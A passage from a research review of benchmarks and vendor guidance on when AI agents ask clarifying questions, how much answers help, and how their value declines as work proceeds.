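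Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably reasonable, because some users had asked to review an action first. In those cases agents asked in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to act. Agents evidently respond when users say they want to be consulted, even if they don't often infer it.

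How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes asking as mainly a property of the model. Given incomplete instructions for managing computer systems, Claude Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs with one harness and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. But OpenAI's harness tripled the rate for Codex-5.1-mini, perhaps because it includes a tool for asking the user. In *AM-Bench* (2026), request rates varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9 points).

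The two results can both be right, because the comparison depends on which models and harnesses the researchers choose. Including one model that never asks, for example, will make the choice of model look important. Developers may be able to change how often an agent asks by adding a tool or changing the instructions, without retraining.

### What developers tell their models

Low rates of asking are partly intentional. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version already included a default to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI adds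 that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

This guidance resembles a value-of-information rule without the numbers. OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. The announcement, which appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values and promises clearer guidance on side effects.

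*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's broad objectives for its models, but Claude's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, directly addresses when to ask questions. The software developer Simon Willison compared the prompts for two versions of Claude and found that the one for Claude Opus 4.7 had a new section on acting and clarifying. Under this section, Claude should make a reasonable attempt when a request leaves out minor details, instead of interviewing the person first. It should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, such as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.

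Anthropic's instruction sets a stricter test for asking than OpenAI's. An assistant can book a flight to "London" without asking which London the user means, so if it followed the instruction literally, it would ask only if it considered the choice of city more than a minor detail. The instruction makes more sense for a chat, where a wrong answer wastes a minute, than for an agent that can make purchases. In its analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so its guidance seems to differ between chats and agents.

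Guidance of this kind also makes the test results harder to interpret. An assistant that followed the Opus 4.7 prompt would answer most of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions directly, and their test would record this as knowing but not showing. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user would have preferred a clarifying question.

### Failing to notice and failing to ask

In tests, agents that haven't been told to ask questions more often ask too few than too many, and many of the questions they do ask are poorly targeted. *CONTRA* reports both problems in coding. Agents that decided for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, an older method that asks when several draft programs behave differently, asked many unnecessary ones. Nobody has shown whether asking too little or too much is more common in real use.

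The remedy for under-asking depends on why it happens. The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly didn't notice gaps. If an agent doesn't notice a gap, value calculations, confidence thresholds and stated assumptions all fail. Rules that don't depend on the agent noticing still work, such as a form with a fixed list of questions, a required approval before payment, or a second program that looks for choices the user never made.

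If the agent notices the gap but answers anyway, its beliefs may be good enough to decide when to ask, using a value calculation or a threshold. The mistake is letting the agent decide whether to act on them. A separate program could take the agent's stated doubts, weigh the value of a question against the burden of asking it, and ask the user if the value is greater. Training that rewards useful questions could also help. More time to think may not, since the small models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested tended to use it to improve the answer.

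For the newest models, failing to ask may now be a bigger problem than failing to learn what the person wants after asking. GPT-6 Astra identified most of what the client wanted when it had to ask, but it asked in fewer than a quarter of runs on PersonaCUABench's information tasks. This comparison is weak because the tasks differ, and the need for questions is clearer in an obviously incomplete software brief than in an ordinary request.

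A better experiment would test the same model on the same tasks. Researchers could let the agent work normally and copy the session just before it acts on a hidden gap. They would ask the copy to list anything it still needs to know, while the original continued undisturbed. Li and colleagues used a similar split in SWE-Clar to keep their test questions from influencing the software. Each gap would fall into one of three groups: the agent asked about it, the copy listed it but the agent didn't ask, or neither mentioned it.

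The experiment would need complete requests as well as incomplete ones, because a model asked to find gaps may invent them, as GPT-4.1 did with half of the clear questions. Researchers could also check the original agent's reasoning. If the agent mentioned the gap there before anyone asked about it, that would be stronger evidence that it had noticed.

Data from real use are missing for sessions in which the agent asked nothing. A company such as Anthropic could pick some of these sessions at random and ask users afterwards whether the agent had assumed something it should have checked. It could also pick sessions in which the agent did ask questions, and ask users whether each question was worth the interruption. Users will overlook some wrong assumptions, so the first survey would give a minimum for how often the agent should have asked.

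## How much answers help, and how early they must come

An agent can notice that information is missing, ask for it and still gain little, either because it would have guessed right anyway or because it has already done too much work based on a wrong guess. Researchers measure how much an answer helps by removing a fact from a task that agents can otherwise complete, then giving it back to the agent.

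### Which gaps matter

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete tasks this way from three existing tests. In MCP-Atlas, agents answer requests using outside tools. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. The researchers removed four kinds of information:

- Goal: what to produce, such as a spreadsheet in a particular format.
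- Constraint: the rules to follow, such as a date range or a spending limit.
- Input: where to find the data, such as the name of a file.
- Context: background knowledge, such as which team "the team" means.

A gap that looks serious may be harmless, so they ran agents on each incomplete task several times. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. The table averages results across five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on MCP-Atlas. Success means completing the task in at least one of three attempts.

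| Type of gap | Nothing missing | Gap, no questions allowed | Gap, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The 10% is low largely by definition, but the recovery to 63% is an empirical result. More than 90% of the benefit of asking came from the outcome-critical half of the tasks, so an agent that asked about every gap would ask many of its questions on the other half, where answers help very little.

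The benefit of asking also depended on the kind of information missing. Letting agents ask raised success by an average of 38 percentage points when a constraint was missing, 36 for an input and 27 for a goal, but only 3 for context. Agents completed 83% of the tasks that lacked context without asking anything.

These figures depend on both how much answers help and how often the agent asks. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and did not improve, which is little evidence of how much answers would have helped it.

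Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With a user described as present and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

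### Supplying the answer at a set moment

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of an answer from the skill of asking. In 84 of these tasks, the researchers removed the agents' ability to ask and instead inserted the missing fact as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The message with the missing fact arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model needed when it had the full request. In two further conditions, the agent had the full request from the start or never got the missing fact. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per test, this came to 6,048 runs.

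The researchers expected an answer to lose value as more of the work came to depend on the missing fact. They express this as a limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer would have added 40 points at the start and a quarter of the work now depends on the missing fact, the answer can add at most 30. A goal shapes nearly everything an agent does, so information about it should lose value quickly. Information about an input affects only the steps that use the data.

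The limit assumes that agents can't undo their work, which is often too pessimistic. For example, an agent that has saved a table in the wrong format can usually convert it.

The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts, for the two kinds of information with the clearest results:

| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
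| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the first row, learning the goal 10% of the way through nearly doubled success, from 40% to 78%, while learning it at 70% made no difference. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and all three models the researchers describe chose the wrong file format when nobody specified one. By the halfway point, two of them had to discard three to five actions and start again.

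MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a message at "10%" came after the first action, or the second in the longest tasks, and a message at "30%" came after one to six actions. Most of the value of knowing the goal therefore disappeared within a few actions. But this row covers only 18 task-model pairs, of which 14 succeeded with the early message and nine with the message at 30%.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, but on MCP-Atlas it kept little of its value. Having the full request raised success by 24 points over never getting the missing information, and supplying that information 30% or 50% of the way through recovered only three of those points.

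On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no clear difference. Even agents with the full request completed only a fifth of those tasks, so an answer could not help much. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through a task still raised success from 46% to 71%.

On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded in 12% of tasks whether they had the full request or never received the missing constraint. But Pu and colleagues had picked MCP-Atlas tasks that leading models could complete, and the models they tested completed at least 87% of them with the full request. Something other than the missing constraint, perhaps the software or the grading, must have held the agents back in the later experiment, so its result doesn't show how much a missing constraint matters. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the missing constraint helped at every point. Agents succeeded in 81% of tasks when they received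 it 10% of the way through, 68% when they received it 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never received it.

The researchers also argue that the timing effects come from the tasks rather than the models, because different models' results were strongly correlated. But the correlations were highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing hardly mattered, so they probably arose mainly because all the models found the same tasks hard.

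### Late answers are often better than none

The abstract of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* states that delaying any kind of clarification past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The full results don't support this. In 22 comparisons between a message sent 70% or 90% of the way through a task and no message, agents did better with the late message in 12, equally well in four and worse in six. Three of those six differed by only one percentage point. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with the late message in all eight comparisons.

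A late answer can do harm. In one example, an agent had already prepared a budget report when it learned that all figures should be in thousands, and converting them sometimes introduced rounding errors. But many of the differences in these results are small enough to be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the input 10% of the way through the task even did better than agents that had it from the start. The researchers found significant gains only for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, and only when the answer came by the 30% point. There were too few tasks to show that later answers were useless.

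A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that late information can help. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, had agents carry out 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. In one version, the user left something out of the first request and added it when the agent was 60% of the way through its original course. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks with the late addition and 13% without it. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, completed 22% with it and 8% without it.

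Zou and colleagues made sure that every late message was essential, so an ordinary clarification would usually help less. Their agents also had time to use the information, and most successes came within about ten actions of the message. Having that time may explain part of the difference from the short tasks in MCP-Atlas. How much an answer helps probably depends on how far the agent has got, how many steps it has left and how easily it can redo its work.

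Late answers waste work even when the task succeeds. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the message at 10% had taken an average of 0.7 actions that they didn't take with the full request, compared with 10.4 for agents that got it at 90%. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on the waste, because an agent that looks around for a missing table may learn something useful.

### When agents chose the moment

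Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks in which agents could ask questions at any time. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2 asked its first question an average of 43% of the way through, and Claude an average of 50%.

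The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. For goals, that conclusion relies mostly on MCP-Atlas, since the timing of goal information made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place. The two percentages also measure different things. The timing of the forced messages is a percentage of the work expected with a full request, while the timing of the questions is a percentage of the actual session, so an agent that asks with its second action and gives up after its fourth is recorded as asking at 50%.

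GPT-5.2 asked questions most often but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues suggest that good questions may matter more than frequent ones, but treat this as a hypothesis. The comparison can't test it, because the models also differ in how well they do office work. Claude asked nothing in 77 of its sessions, so some or all of its 11 successes could have come without a question. The researchers' description of the questions also doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which definition of the first quarter to use, while Claude's were broader.

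A fairer test would have the same model do the work every time and change only which model asks the questions. If that model did better with Claude's questions and the answers to them than with GPT-5.2's, the questions would be the likely reason.

### Good questions can replace further questions

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test, because it varies how a model chooses its questions while the same model does the task. In one method, the model drafts several possible solutions and five candidate questions, then works out which answer to each question fits each solution. It asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. If 20 draft programs split ten to ten on a question, the answer gives one bit of information. If they split 18 to two, it gives about 0.47 bits.

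The researchers tested this on programming problems with incomplete descriptions. The model could ask what the finished program should output for a given input, and a correct program supplied the answer. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 47 difficult problems:

| Questions answered | Correct programs, ordinary questions | Correct programs, selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 35.9% |
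| 1 | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Two selected questions helped more than four ordinary ones. The benefit of each selected question shrank quickly, from 32 points for the first to 1.5 for the fourth. A rule that only counts questions, ignoring their quality, would stop one of these systems too early or the other too late.

Better selection mattered less on an easier set of problems, where GPT-4o-mini reached about 84% after four questions with either method. The answers were also more reliable than a person's would be, and few users could work out a program's correct output in their heads. Some of the improvement may have come from having worked examples rather than learning what the user meant.

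In a guessing game about animals, treating all the sampled animals as equally likely worked better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities. With GPT-3.5, the average score after ten questions was 6.2 out of 10 with equal weights and 4.1 with the model's weights. Kobalczyk and colleagues think the model's probabilities favoured the wrong animals. They leave open when to stop asking.

### Knowing exactly when enough is known

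Huang and colleagues' benchmark of problems with missing facts has an exact stopping point, which comes when every remaining possibility gives the same answer. The number of missing facts is the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, whatever their values. The researchers can therefore check separately whether a model got enough information and whether it answered correctly.

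This separation reveals mistakes that accuracy alone would hide. The table shows results on logic problems with three missing facts, where the program answering the questions gave away as little as it could:

| Model | Got enough information | Answered correctly | Kept asking after it had enough | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 79.0% | 5.5 |
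| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% | 2.8 |

GPT-5 usually asked too many questions and Gemini 3 Flash usually asked too few. Each problem had a true-or-false answer, so Gemini would have been right about 70% of the time if it had guessed at random whenever it lacked information. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it asked enough questions.

The same model can be good at judging when to stop asking questions on one kind of problem and bad at it on another. On school maths problems with four missing numbers, GPT-5-mini got everything it needed 99.8% of the time and almost never asked an unnecessary question. The equations make it fairly obvious which numbers are missing, while in the logic problems a model has to work out which facts matter.

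Telling models how many facts were missing helped them only modestly to identify which ones. A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, such conversations ended with enough information at most five percentage points less often than those that began with a useful question. Models also usually did better when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. This favours choosing each question after seeing the last answer, although it interrupts the person more often.

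The order of the questions also mattered in medical problems. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a patient has arm pain, and the useful next question depends on whether the pain is worst in the hand or the forearm. Models that asked in the right order gave more correct final answers, even among those that eventually got all the facts. The order may not have caused the mistakes, though, because a model that understands the condition poorly is likely both to ask in the wrong order and to misread the answers.

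Models also differed in how well they used the answers. The researchers gave several models the same finished game of 20 questions and asked each to name the object. Stronger models were right more often.

### A clock as well as a count

Most stopping rules track quantities such as questions asked, confidence gained or answers that changed nothing. An agent that works while it asks must also consider how much of its work depends on a guess. An answer can become less valuable as the work proceeds, even if the agent's uncertainty stays the same.

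This is a reason to ask early, but some gaps appear only once the work begins, as in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks. Starting the work can also make a question unnecessary.

Suppose an agent preparing a sales report doesn't know which table lists the customers. Knowing the right table now would add 10 to the report's value, and asking carries a penalty of 5, so asking now is worth 5. If the agent explores the database first, it has a 60% chance of finding the table by itself, and it asks only if it fails. But it will have done some work by then, so knowing the right table adds only 8. Exploring first is worth 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 6, which is better than asking now.

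If exploring reduced the value of the information to 6, waiting would be worth only 4, and the agent should ask at once. It should also ask at once if the user would turn to something else while it explored and the interruption would raise the question's cost from 5 to 8, because waiting would then be worth 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 4.8.

Gulati and colleagues advise agents to check goals within the first few actions and to ask about inputs in the first half of the work. The advice about goals seems sensible, though the evidence for such a short window comes almost entirely from MCP-Atlas. A cutoff set as a share of the work is hard to apply, because an agent rarely knows in advance how long a task will take. The agent could instead estimate how much work it would have to redo if its current guess were wrong, and reconsider asking whenever that amount is about to jump. If the number of questions is limited,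 the agent should save at least one for gaps that appear later.

None of these experiments measured how the value of an answer changes for real users. A study could let an agent work normally and, whenever it wanted to ask something, randomly decide whether to put the question to the user immediately, later or not at all. It would need to use tasks in which mistakes are easy to undo, and it should measure:

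- how good the user finds the result, and how much the agent had to redo
- how long the user takes to reply, and what the agent does in the meantime
- how much the user would pay to avoid a question at that moment
- whether the user could have answered earlier, or had to see some of the work first.

The last measurement matters because simulated users have their answers ready from the start. If people often discover what they want only when they see a draft, early questions may get worse answers than late ones. The best time to ask would then be later than these experiments suggest.

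The study would also have to be much larger than the experiments so far. To reliably detect a rise in success from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 tasks for each moment they tested, plus the same number with no question. With five moments, as in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, they would need about 2,300 tasks for a single kind of missing information.
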